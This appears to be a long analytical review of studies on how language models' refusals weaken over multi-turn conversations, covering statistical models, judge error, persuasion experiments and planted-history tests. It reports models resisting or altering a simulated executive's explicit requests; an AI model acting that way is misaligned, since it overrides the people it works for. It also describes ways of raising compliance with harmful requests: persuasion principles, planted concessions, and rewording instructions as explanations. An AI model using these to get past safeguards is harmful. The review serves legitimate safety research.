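Salmani and Lewis tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and the other for information about building weapons. The simulated user was a copy of the model being tested, so neither side was more capable than the other. Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

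The results are reported by depth, which is a message's place in the conversation, counting both sides from 0. The user's opening request is depth 0, the model's first reply is depth 1 and the user's next message is depth 2. Depth 11 is the model's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its 51st.

| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
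| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The figures for the sixth reply come from an experiment with branching conversations. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, and both sides kept writing two responses to each message until the sixth reply. Each tree ends in 2,048 replies, and the researchers generated ten trees for each model and request.

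All 2,048 replies descend from the same two first replies, so they provide much less evidence than 2,048 independent replies would. With ten trees, each first-reply rate is based on only 20 replies, and Gemma's 85% is 17 out of 20. A model whose true rate was 86% would score 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. The true starting rates could therefore be somewhat lower than the measured ones, though not low enough to remove the decline.

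The figures for the 51st reply come from 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. The decline began around the second reply and then became more gradual.

### Why a fixed chance doesn't fit

Lasting differences between conversations can lower a hazard but not the safe-response rate, because that rate counts every conversation at every reply. If each conversation had its own fixed chance of an unsafe reply, the average safe-response rate would be the same at the 51st reply as at the first. In all six rows of the table, that rate fell by more than half.

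A fixed chance applies to repeating the same request, but the simulated user wrote a new message each time, so the later messages may have been easier to grant. Salmani and Lewis found that the user's messages became safer overall.

This rules out an increase in openly harmful messages from the user. However, milder messages could also produce more unsafe labels, because a model has less reason to refuse a mild question and its answer may still contain something the classifier counts as unsafe. This is a particular risk with the medical request. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the document that describes the classifier, includes replies containing specialized medical advice in its unsafe category "specialized advice". A model that moved from refusing a dangerous request to answering ordinary medical questions could therefore receive unsafe labels without fulfilling the original request.

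All three models ended with fewer safe replies to the medical request than to the weapons request, which fits this explanation. But there was only one request of each kind, so the difference could have many other causes. The explanation also accounts less well for the weapons conversations, where the share of safe replies still fell to between 36% and 44%.

Salmani and Lewis suggest that another possible cause is models' uneven use of information across a long text. An early instruction or warning might count for less by the 51st reply. That would be a form of erosion, but concessions would not cause it.

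### Two states are enough

Even if the decline did come from the model's earlier replies, the effect need not build up. Suppose that only the latest reply matters. After a safe reply, the next one has a 14% chance of being unsafe. After an unsafe reply, the next one has a 6% chance of being safe. If s(t) is the share of replies that are safe at turn t, then

s(t + 1) = 0.86 × s(t) + 0.06 × (1 − s(t)).

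The table starts from a first reply that is always safe.

| Reply | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 6th | 11th | 21st | 51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at this reply | 100% | 86% | 75% | 53% | 38% | 31% | 30% |
| No unsafe reply so far | 100% | 86% | 74% | 47% | 22% | 5% | 0.1% |

The safe-response rate stops falling at 30% because equal numbers of conversations then turn safe and unsafe. Out of 100 conversations, 14% of the 30 in the safe state turn unsafe and 6% of the 70 in the unsafe state turn safe, which is 4.2 in each direction.

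These numbers are close to what Salmani and Lewis found. Averaged over the six rows of their table, 49% of sixth replies and about 30% of 51st replies were safe. Yet in the two-state model, the chance that the next reply is unsafe depends only on whether the latest reply was safe. If the latest reply was unsafe, the chance is the same whether the conversation has had one unsafe reply or twenty.

The hazard in this model also stays constant. After forty safe replies, the chance of a first failure at the next reply is 14%, the same as after one. The safe-response rate falls only because a conversation is less likely to return to safe replies after a failure than it is to fail after a safe reply. The equivalent in an auction would be bidders who are no more likely to make their first reckless bid late than early, but who tend to continue once they have made it.

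The model reproduces all six rows of the results if the two chances are chosen separately for each row. The chance of turning unsafe then ranges from about 12% to 18%, and the chance of turning safe again from about 3% to 9%. This fit is weak evidence for the model, because two adjustable numbers can nearly always match two later measurements.

How the rate changes between those measurements is a better test. The two-state rate barely changes after the 21st reply, but Salmani and Lewis describe a further decline well after that, near the end of their long conversations. If this decline is more than noise, the chance of failing, the chance of recovering, or both must have changed. Accumulated pressure would predict a higher chance of failing or a lower chance of recovering, but changes in the user's messages or in the classifier's accuracy could also explain the decline.

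### Checking whether only the latest reply matters

The medical conversations that Jamil and Schmitt collected allow a more direct check, since they published the number of conversations that followed each sequence of labels. If only the latest reply matters, the third reply should be unsafe equally often after a given second reply, whatever the first reply was. These rates, calculated from their counts, leave out the few conversations with a partial leak in the first two replies:

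| First reply | Second reply | Conversations | Third reply unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1,092 | 12.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 81 | 14.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1,565 | 66.3% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 936 | 87.5% |

Whether the second reply was labelled safe or unsafe makes by far the largest difference. Unsafe replies come in runs, as the two-state model requires. When the second reply is safe, the label of the first makes little difference, although 81 conversations are too few to rule out a modest effect.

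When the second reply was unsafe, the third was unsafe much more often if the first had been too, so the simplest two-state model is wrong for these conversations. The gap appears in all eight models, from about 10 percentage points in Llama 4 Maverick to 35 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it isn't just a result of pooling weak models with strong ones. The simulated user's reactions can't explain it either, because every model received the same fixed messages.

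Concessions that add up would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how easily scenarios draw unsafe replies, because two unsafe replies are a stronger sign of an easy scenario than one. Jamil and Schmitt recommend giving every model the same safe first reply, so that the earlier text doesn't vary with the model's own tendencies. Experiments that plant or alter replies take this idea further.

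### Errors by the judge

A classifier can also create or hide a trend by making different mistakes early and late in a conversation. Mistakes at a constant rate are less of a problem. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of unsafe English replies and wrongly flags 11% of safe ones, averaged over its categories in an in-house test. If s is the true share of safe replies, the classifier would then report

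0.89 × s + 0.31 × (1 − s).

A true fall from 100% to 30% would appear as a fall from 89% to 48%. Constant error rates make a decline look smaller, but they can't create the appearance of a decline when there is none.

The same formula shows that these average error rates don't fit the experiment by Salmani and Lewis. They would keep the reported share between 31% and 89%, apart from sampling variation, but the measured rates run from 100% down to 15%. The classifier must have been more accurate on some of these replies than it was on average, or its errors must have changed as the conversations went on.

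In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 4, on short unsafe passages placed inside long neutral texts. As the surrounding text grew, the classifiers missed far more unsafe material, while most continued to recognize safe material. Their performance fell much less when the whole text was unsafe, so the main problem was dilution rather than length itself. A classifier with this weakness would mislabel more unsafe replies as safe late in a conversation, so the real decline in safety would be steeper than the measured one.

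Salmani and Lewis acknowledge, however, that if the classifier is given the whole conversation, the increasingly adversarial content may affect the score. After fifty requests for a harmful answer, the classifier might flag a harmless fifty-first reply. This error would make the replies look less safe over time, even if their safety didn't change. Scoring each reply again without the earlier conversation would check for this. Salmani and Lewis refer to such a comparison but don't give its results.

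*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five judge models on the same replies with and without harmless encyclopedia passages attached to the user's question. The added passages alone reversed about 8% of the verdicts. The researchers checked 150 of the reversals by hand, and 64% had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Even if they all went in the same direction, reversals at this rate would explain only a small part of a drop of 40 points or more. But a long argument about weapons is a much stronger influence than an encyclopedia passage, so it could reverse more verdicts.

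Human labels are the best safeguard against an automated judge's errors, but so far they cover only short conversations. Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations in the study by Jamil and Schmitt. The judge agreed with their final labels on 96% of first replies and 93% of second and third replies. It missed more failures than it falsely reported, putting the share of conversations with an unsafe reply at 66.0%, compared with the physicians' 70.5%. Errors that small can't explain the large changes between turns in that study, but the labels cover only three turns, so they are little evidence of how accurate the judge would be after fifty.

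### When the failure is a wrong answer

Li and colleagues studied the time to a model's first failure, which is the right quantity for deciding whether resistance weakens, but they defined failure as an incorrect answer rather than an unsafe one. They asked nine models 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. A user then challenged the answer up to eight times. Some challenges just asked whether the model was sure, while others were rude, claimed expertise or proposed a wrong answer. The data cover 36,951 turns.

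Giving up a correct answer resembles giving up a refusal, because in both cases the user adds pressure, usually without new evidence. But a model may be unsure of its answer, and then it is sensible to reconsider. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests however users feel about it, but don't give them a similar instruction for algebra problems. A similar pattern in the two tasks would therefore be suggestive at best.

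To study how changes in the conversation affect the risk, the researchers used a language model to represent the meaning of each user message as a list of numbers and measured the distance between successive messages, which they call drift. A large jump from one message to the next was associated with early failure. For GPT-4o, they estimated the hazard at about 4.7 times its usual level. Cumulative drift, the running total of the jumps, seemed to have the opposite effect and lengthened the expected time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that cumulative drift is "genuinely protective" and that models adapt as a conversation shifts.

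A running total of drift can only grow, so a conversation that lasts longer has more time to build one up. Suppose each message after the first adds 0.5 to the total and drift has no effect on whether the model fails. A conversation that fails at the third round has a total of 1.0, while one that lasts eight rounds has a total of 3.5. Comparing totals with survival times would make drift look protective, even though the total is higher only because the conversation lasted longer. Such a comparison is therefore not good evidence against the idea that a long conversation gradually wears a model down.

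The factors of 1.4 to 2.6 come from statistical models that use summaries of drift for each whole conversation. If those summaries cover every round the conversation lasted, they partly reveal the outcome the models are supposed to predict. One of the models had an error score of 0.000 at the eighth round. A real forecast of an uncertain event should not be that accurate, so either the summaries or the scoring method probably gave the model information about the outcome.

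Li and colleagues also fitted a Cox model, which avoids this problem by comparing conversations that have reached the same round. Greater cumulative drift was again associated with a lower hazard. But if large jumps cause failures, the conversations that survive several of them will mostly be about questions the language model knows well, and these would have a low hazard even if the language model did not adapt at all. The user's messages also came from eight templates, so much of the measured drift probably reflects the order of the challenge types.

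The paper's finding that drift is protective conflicts with its later analysis, which describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk. The high-risk group had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. The description of the groups may be a mistake, because the high-risk group's median varies from 4.1 to 4.6 rounds depending on the statistical model. If the researchers had sorted the conversations by drift, the groups and their medians would have been the same in every model. They may have sorted them by predicted risk instead.

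The analysis also doesn't establish that the risk of failure grows from round to round. Li and colleagues describe the risk as accelerating, and a Weibull curve fits their data best. Its hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), which rises if k is above one, stays level if k equals one and falls if k is below one, so a good fit alone doesn't show whether the risk rises or falls. The eight challenges also apply different kinds of pressure, so a rise could come from a stronger challenge appearing late.

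The most practical result is a warning system that estimates the chance of failure within the next two rounds. On 140 test conversations, it gave a warning before 76% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations without a failure. Failures are therefore partly predictable. But the system also uses which model is answering and the subject and difficulty of the question, and a forecast based on those would work even if earlier turns had no influence.

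### Training on whole conversations

If models fail in long conversations because developers train them mostly on single requests, training them on conversations should help. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SaFeR-Steer* with two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text. They first trained each version on 12,934 conversations with safe and helpful replies. Another model then played an adversarial user, adapting to the replies, and also scored them. The reward combined a conversation's average score with its lowest, so that good replies couldn't fully make up for a bad one.

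The researchers measured survival with the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the hazard at each turn and multiplies together the chances of getting through each turn without failing. A conversation that ends early without failing counts only toward the estimates for the turns it had.

| Model | Free of failure through turn 8, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 6.0% | 67.7% |
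| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.9% | 71.2% |

A conversation can fail this test even if the model gives no harmful help. The judge scores each reply from −3 to 3, and a conversation fails at the first score below 2. The scoring guide gives a bare refusal 0, so it counts as a failure. However, this strict threshold doesn't explain the improvement after training. When Hu and colleagues lowered it so that only replies with some harmful content counted as failures, the share of conversations that lasted ten turns without failing rose from 9% before training to 80% after it.

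Training clearly postponed the first failure, but it may have done so by making the model less likely to fail at every turn, including the first, rather than by stopping it from weakening as the conversation went on. A constant failure risk of about 30% per turn would account for the smaller model's 6.0% survival rate before training, and a constant risk of about 5% would account for the 67.7% after it.

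Hu and colleagues also trained the smaller model on single requests. The untrained model passed 12.6% of conversations in the multi-turn test. Training on example replies to single requests raised this to 21.8%, while training on example conversations raised it to 41.6%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the single-request version to 17.1% and raised the conversation version to 55.5%. These results support the idea that refusals learned from isolated requests don't carry over well to conversations. The conversation version could equally have done better because its training conversations resembled the test conversations, since the same process generated both.

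Part of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn results comes from how the tests are scored. One version of the larger model, trained by an earlier method on single requests, passed 82.5% of single-turn tests but only 36.7% of multi-turn ones. A reply must get the top safety score of 3 to pass a single-turn test. The replies in a multi-turn test must average at least 2.8, so in a six-turn conversation at most one can score 2 and the rest must score 3. If a model had a fixed 82.5% chance of a top score at every turn, it would pass between 32% and 72% of six-turn conversations, depending on how often its other replies scored 2. The observed 36.7% is within that range, so the drop could occur even if the risk of an unsafe answer did not rise from turn to turn.

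Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their later turns are also harder, because the adversarial requests escalate and become better hidden, so their results don't isolate the effect of length. *SafeMT* (2025), an outside benchmark of conversations about images, reports that harmful replies generally become more common in conversations with more turns, but Hu and colleagues' results on it were uneven. Before training, attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-3B succeeded 25.6% of the time in two-turn conversations, 41.9% in four-turn ones and 33.5% in eight-turn ones. After training, the success rate was much lower but rose steadily with length, from 6.2% to 20.8%.

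In some settings, conversations are safer than single requests. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) found unsafe responses in 5.2% of 655 multi-turn conversations and 14.7% of 617 single-turn ones. The difference remained when the researchers separated questions that fitted the medical evidence from questions that went against it. Questions that went against the evidence, which invite the model to endorse a bad treatment, had an unsafe response rate of 21.2% with a single turn and 8.1% with several. People asking about cancer treatment are not usually trying to break down a refusal, and further turns may reveal what they need or allow the model to correct a misunderstanding.

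## Whether earlier concessions cause later ones

The medical conversations that Jamil and Schmitt collected couldn't show whether one unsafe reply led to the next, because a model that is lenient about a scenario will probably give more than one unsafe reply to it even if the first doesn't influence the later ones. More conversations of the same kind would measure this pattern more precisely but wouldn't show what causes it.

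An experimenter can break this link by writing a concession into one copy of a conversation and a refusal into another, regardless of what the model would have said. If the final request is worded identically in both copies and leaves the model the same amount to grant, any later difference between them must come from the history. An experimenter can also use random variation in the model's own replies. If a model sometimes refuses and sometimes partly grants the same opening request, the experimenter can compare its next replies across runs of that request alone.

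### Changes that involve no commitment

An experiment that meets these conditions can show that the conversation history affects the model's answer, but that history contains more than the model's commitments. Suppose a user spends ten turns planning a school concert and then asks for the lyrics of a song. The model has not agreed to anything it would normally refuse. But the conversation suggests that the user is a music teacher, it has been about songs for some time, and the model's input is much longer than if the user had asked for the lyrics at the start. Any of these differences could change the model's answer.

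The changed-context explanation for later concessions is that the conversation alters the topic, framing or length of the input, with no commitment involved. It covers more than cases where the user ends up asking for something else, because the surrounding text can change how the model interprets a request even when the wording stays the same.

If commitment causes the later concessions, the effect should depend on what the assistant granted or refused in its earlier replies. But if the context causes them, the same information should work about as well when the user supplies it, even if the assistant's earlier replies are neutral.

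### A large effect from one earlier answer

The largest experiment in this area is by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They tested whether seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, such as authority and scarcity, make models more likely to help produce regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt that didn't. They ran every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompts 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. On average, the principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

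The commitment principle raised it the most, from 47% to 83%. In that condition, the conversation already contained a similar but easier request, which the assistant had answered in full. According to Jordan, who later tested all three models, the experimenters scripted that earlier answer. The final request was the same in both conditions. On GPT-5 mini, commitment raised the share of replies that weren't refusals from 32.7% to 65.8%.

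This is strong evidence that earlier conversation can weaken a refusal, but weaker evidence that commitment was the cause, because the control for this principle was a request with no earlier conversation. The treatment added an exchange, which also made the conversation longer, established a technical topic and gave the model a detailed answer that it could use as a pattern for the next one. A user who has just discussed a related subject may also seem more likely to have a professional interest in it.

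The prompts for another principle, reciprocity, give some idea of what related material does without an earlier reply from the assistant. The user supplied similar technical information in both the treatment and the control, and only the effort the user claimed to have put into it differed. Compliance was 31% in one and 24% in the other, well below the 47% for the cold request. So related information alone doesn't seem to be enough to raise compliance, and it may matter that the earlier answer appears as the assistant's own. But this comparison is between prompts from two parts of the experiment, and supplying such material may itself make a model more likely to refuse.

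Framing had large effects of its own. The seven control prompts used none of the persuasion principles and asked the same models about the same substances, yet their average compliance rates ranged from 19% to 57%. That spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, changing a single detail about who was asking raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for one substance from 6% to 66%, even though the model had made no earlier concession in either case.

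Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on the wording. Meincke and Shapiro also told the psychology news site PsyPost that newer models comply much less when they detect a persuasion tactic (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). So an experiment on commitment may partly measure how well the prompt hides its purpose.

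### Four histories before the same request

Jordan's main experiment compares several histories before an identical final request. The 60 items each ask for the model's opinion on which institution of some kind, such as an airline or an advertising agency, is the worst in some respect. Every item ran ten times on each of nine models under four conditions:

- as a cold request
- after a harmless factual question about the same kind of institution, which the model answered
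- after a much larger and more extreme version of the request, which the model usually declined
- after an extreme request taken from an unrelated item, which the model also usually declined

Two judge models labelled each final reply, and a reply counted as compliance only if both labelled it that way. The table gives the share of final requests that each model granted. The figures for the unrelated refusal come from a separate set of conversations. In that set, the rates for cold requests and related refusals were within about two percentage points of those in the table.

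| Model | Cold | After a harmless answer | After an unrelated refusal | After a related refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
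| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

Answering one harmless question made all nine models less likely to grant the final request, by 17.8 points on average. If any completed exchange made a model more cooperative, that likelihood would have risen. The examples account predicts no change rather than a large fall, since a strict assistant and a lenient one would both answer a factual question. Perhaps the fall is an effect of context rather than commitment, because a factual question sets a factual tone in which an unsupported opinion about a real company seems out of place.

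Just after refusing a larger request, some models complied more often with a smaller one and others complied less often. Compliance rose by 36.5 points on Opus 5 and fell by 23.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two complied at similar rates when there was no earlier request. The split mostly follows the company that made the model, and model size doesn't explain it. The models also don't seem to have recognized a tactic, because none of the 5,400 replies after a related refusal mentions one.

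The related refusal led to more compliance than the unrelated one on all nine models. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 22.8 points and was statistically significant on seven. This is hard to explain with a simple version of the examples account, under which a refusal of nearly the same request should be the more relevant example and so make another refusal more likely.

Jordan suggests that the model continues the policy it stated in its refusal. For example, if a model declines to rank every airline as a matter of objective fact, its reason doesn't apply to a request for a single opinion. Opus 5 also ended its refusal by offering to do something else in 90.1% of cases, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. When such an offer covered the smaller request, the model was much more likely to grant that request. On this reading, a refusal can contain a commitment to a concession. But the link between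 offers and concessions disappeared once Jordan accounted for the content of the request and whether the model had really refused the larger one, so the offers may not have caused the concessions.

### A misleading comparison in the same data

The two judges scored 57.5% of Opus 5's replies to the larger request as complete refusals. Most of the others partly or fully granted it. Opus 5 granted the smaller request 42.3% of the time after a complete refusal and at least 97% of the time after any other first reply.

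The model wrote those first replies itself, and it probably ranked some kinds of institution more readily than others. The same tendency would have led it to grant the smaller request even without an earlier concession. Sorting the conversations this way would therefore make earlier concessions appear to have an enormous effect.

Such differences can distort a comparison substantially, as they did for the effect of refusals. Opus 5 granted 29.3% of cold requests and 42.3% of requests that followed a complete refusal, an apparent gain of 13 points. When Jordan kept only the complete refusals and compared each item with itself, the gain was 33.7 points, or 27.0 if every conversation counts equally. The simple comparison understated the gain because complete refusals were concentrated on items that the model was also less likely to grant cold.

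### How far these results extend

All 60 items are of one narrow type. A language model helped to write them, and Jordan kept only items that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four cold tries. Two coding agents judged that in 53 of the 60 cases the model had refused because it would be guessing, not because the answer would do harm, so the results may be weak evidence about refusals meant to prevent harm.

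Jordan therefore ran the same four conditions on requests from public test sets that had drawn both refusals and other replies in the earlier four-retry screen. A refused larger request didn't significantly raise compliance on any of the six models tested. The biggest gain was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. Compliance fell by 13.3 points on Opus 5, but with only 30 items the true effect could be anywhere from a 33-point fall to a 7-point rise. The harmless question no longer lowered compliance either, so the drop it caused on the opinion items isn't a general effect of having an earlier turn.

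Most of the refused test-set requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. To see whether this was why the models refused, Jordan had 265 of them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and sent each new version four times as a cold request. The models answered 263 of the 265 all four times. If rewriting had made no difference, they would have done so for about 29.

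No conversation history in these experiments had as consistent an effect as asking for an explanation instead of instructions. If a conversation starts with a request for instructions and ends with a request for an explanation, the model will therefore often answer, whatever happened in between.

### Why one earlier answer helped and another hurt

The two studies share three models, but only GPT-5 mini is known to be the same fixed version in both, and its results seem to conflict. An earlier answer raised its compliance by 33.1 points in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues and lowered it by 34.5 points in Jordan's. The final requests were very different, and so were the scoring rules, since Jordan didn't count partial answers as compliance. The earlier answers also differed, because the assistant in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues had answered a request of the same kind as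 the final one, while in Jordan's it had answered a factual question that any assistant would answer.

Jordan's harmless questions were about the same kinds of institution as the final requests, so answering an earlier question doesn't by itself weaken a refusal, even when the topic is the same. The earlier reply seems to matter when it shows how the assistant handles requests of the same sort, which fits the examples account. But Jordan's experiment can't confirm this, because none of its conditions was designed to have the model first grant something it might have refused.

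### Planted refusals and planted acceptances

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, supply the missing condition. They collected 150 real questions about computer security from a public forum, and three experts sorted them into 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk requests. Before each ambiguous request, the researchers inserted a made-up history in which the user had asked the same thing before and the assistant had either accepted twice or refused twice. The two histories differed only in the assistant's replies. Eight models answered all 50 ambiguous requests after each history, giving 400 results per history.

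| History before the final request | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 75.3% |
| Two planted refusals | 57.8% |
| Two planted acceptances | 81.0% |

In 106 of the 400 pairs of replies, the difference was in the expected direction, with full compliance after the planted acceptances but not after the planted refusals. Only 13 pairs differed in the opposite direction. The user's messages were the same in both histories, so the topic and the number of turns can't explain the difference.

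The middle row comes closest to a direct test of persistence. Models were less likely to fully answer a request repeated after two planted refusals than one made only once. This is the opposite of what we would expect if persistence wore them down. It also contradicts the idea that each attempt has the same chance of success, which would have left the rate at 75.3%. The models still fully answered 397 of 400 clearly harmless requests after planted refusals.

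Yang and colleagues note that refusals had a stronger effect than acceptances, lowering compliance by 17.5 points where acceptances raised it by only 5.75. The earlier toy calculation, with a strict assistant and a lenient one, had it the other way round, but the examples account predicts both results. Suppose a model grants a share p of cold requests and treats an earlier reply as evidence about what kind of assistant is answering. Evidence can't be expected to push an estimate in one direction on average, so the possible rise and the possible fall must balance once each is weighted by how often it would occur:

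p × rise = (1 − p) × fall.

The rarer kind of reply therefore has the larger effect. Concessions were rare in the toy calculation, but here the models granted three quarters of cold requests, so a refusal should have moved them about three times as far as an acceptance. The measured effects were 17.5 points for refusals and 5.75 for acceptances, which is about that ratio. A match this close must be partly luck, because the formula describes one earlier reply rather than two, and the small effect of acceptances varied when the researchers repeated part of the experiment. The gap between refusals and acceptances remained large in the repeat, at 15.7 points.

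Planting an acceptance of the same request is a problem because an assistant that has already agreed has less left to decide. So the researchers also planted acceptances of an unrelated task, matched for length, before 20 of the requests. Full compliance was 42% after refusals, 68% after unrelated acceptances and 77% after acceptances of the same request.

Most of that gap doesn't depend on the assistant having accepted the same task. But the comparison is with planted refusals rather than cold requests, so it doesn't show that accepting just any task weakens a refusal. If related acceptances raised compliance about six points above the cold-request rate, as in the main experiment, then unrelated ones left it about four points below that rate. Much of the gap would then come from refusals making the models stricter.

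In a further test, which used a gradual approach, the assistant in the planted dialogue explained the task, discussed whether it was feasible and gave a limited demonstration. The user then asked for another version. If concessions like this partial help wore down a model's resistance step by step, compliance should have risen. Over 600 replies, full compliance instead fell from 74.2% for direct requests to 57.2% for the gradual approach, though it rose for two of the eight models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol.

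Among replies that changed from full compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. The sequence of steps may have signaled where the user was heading, or the limited demonstration may have served as an example of where to stop. But the final message differed from the direct request, and compliance also fell on benign questions, from 199 to 180 out of 200. Some of the drop could come from the dialogue's odd format.

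### Sticking to earlier answers in ordinary tasks

If a model's own replies shape its later ones, the effect should also appear in conversations where the model has nothing to refuse. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 150 real conversations, using GPT-5.2 to write the replies they studied. An automated judge found that the model relied too heavily on an earlier reply in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). Most often, it kept to the content or style of an earlier answer after the user had asked for something else.

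To test whether length caused the problem, the researchers took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced all the earlier replies with irrelevant text of the same length. The problem disappeared in every case. That counts against length as the cause, but the perfect result was partly due to the experiment's design, since a model can't carry over code or a false fact that is no longer in its context. The researchers also regenerated only replies that the judge had flagged, and some of those would probably have improved on a second try even with the history unchanged.

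In one of the new replies, GPT-5.2 apologized for the earlier assistant replies, which it described as "unrelated garbage text", even though it had written none of them. At least in this case, the model treated the text in the assistant's turns as its own, which is relevant to every experiment that plants a conversation history.

A more controlled test comes from Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*. A model watches a short video and has to work out, for example, which object the user is thinking of. The clues arrive one per turn, and the model can reply after each. The video stays in its input throughout, so it can always check an early guess against the evidence. For 3,218 such questions, the researchers edited the model's earlier replies and had it answer the last turn again. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

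| Model | Own replies kept | Replies deleted | Replaced with "Noted." | Wrong answer planted | Right answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 90.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 76.9 |
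| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 | 59.1 |

All six models did better when the researchers deleted the models' earlier replies. Deleting text also shifts everything after it, which can affect a model's output, so for the five open models the researchers also hid the replies while keeping every other position unchanged. The gains were about the same.

The planted answers affected some models much more than others. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 92.7% of the time after a planted right answer and 15.7% of the time after a planted wrong one, so it mostly repeated the answer it appeared to have given. GPT-4.1's accuracy differed by only 13 points between the two cases. Finding that one model sticks to its earlier replies is therefore weak evidence that another will.

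Kimi-VL-A3B provides a clear example of imitation. When its earlier replies all read "Noted.", it gave that as its final answer to 2,126 of the 3,218 questions. It was copying the pattern, since the earlier replies contained no position to defend and no effort to justify.

Suresh and colleagues also measured how much the model's answers depended on the video. They greyed out either the frames that showed the relevant event or the same number of other frames. When the model got all the clues at once, greying out the relevant frames lowered accuracy by 15.0 points more than greying out the others. When the clues came in a conversation that kept the model's own replies, the difference was only 5.7 points, and it went back up to 13.7 when the replies were deleted. The answers therefore depended less on the video when the model's earlier replies were in the conversation.

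Earlier conversation can also make a model refuse a harmless request. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) had six models each spend ten rounds advising a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. The executive then reversed the decision and asked for a document to carry out the reversal, such as an email offering the employee the job back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the document in 4 of 45 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Five of the models were also given the same requests without the earlier rounds, and they produced the document every time.

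Of the 197 documents the models delivered, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't asked for, such as added apologies. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of 90 replies wrote an email announcing that decision. Another 45 withheld the email, and 36 wrote one announcing something else, such as a delay.

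Models can evidently hold to a position from earlier in a conversation against a direct instruction. It is less clear whether they were holding to their own position or the executive's, because the executive had argued for the original decision in the same ten rounds. When a model stalled instead of refusing outright, it usually cited the executive's earlier statements. Kimi and GLM-5 also resisted rehiring the employee far more than they resisted closing the job for good, so their assessment of the decision itself also affected their responses. To isolate the effect of the model's own replies, Yang would have had to keep the executive's messages fixed and change only what the model had said.

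## Whether language models escalate after sunk costs

Researchers have tested escalation by giving a model an investment that is going badly and asking whether to put in more. They have used Staw's task, search problems and, once, the dollar auction. These are closer tests of escalation than the case in which several models resisted helping an executive rehire an employee, because those models were keeping to an earlier plan on which nobody had spent anything.

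### A model as the financial officer

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger ran 6,500 trials on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. The first 2,000 copied Staw's design, with the model as the financial executive who splits $20 million between two divisions. In half the trials the model had made the earlier $10 million investment itself, and in the other half a predecessor had. These are the average amounts that went to the division funded first:

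| | Model made the first choice | Predecessor made it |
|---|---|---|
| Division did well | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |
| Division did badly | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |

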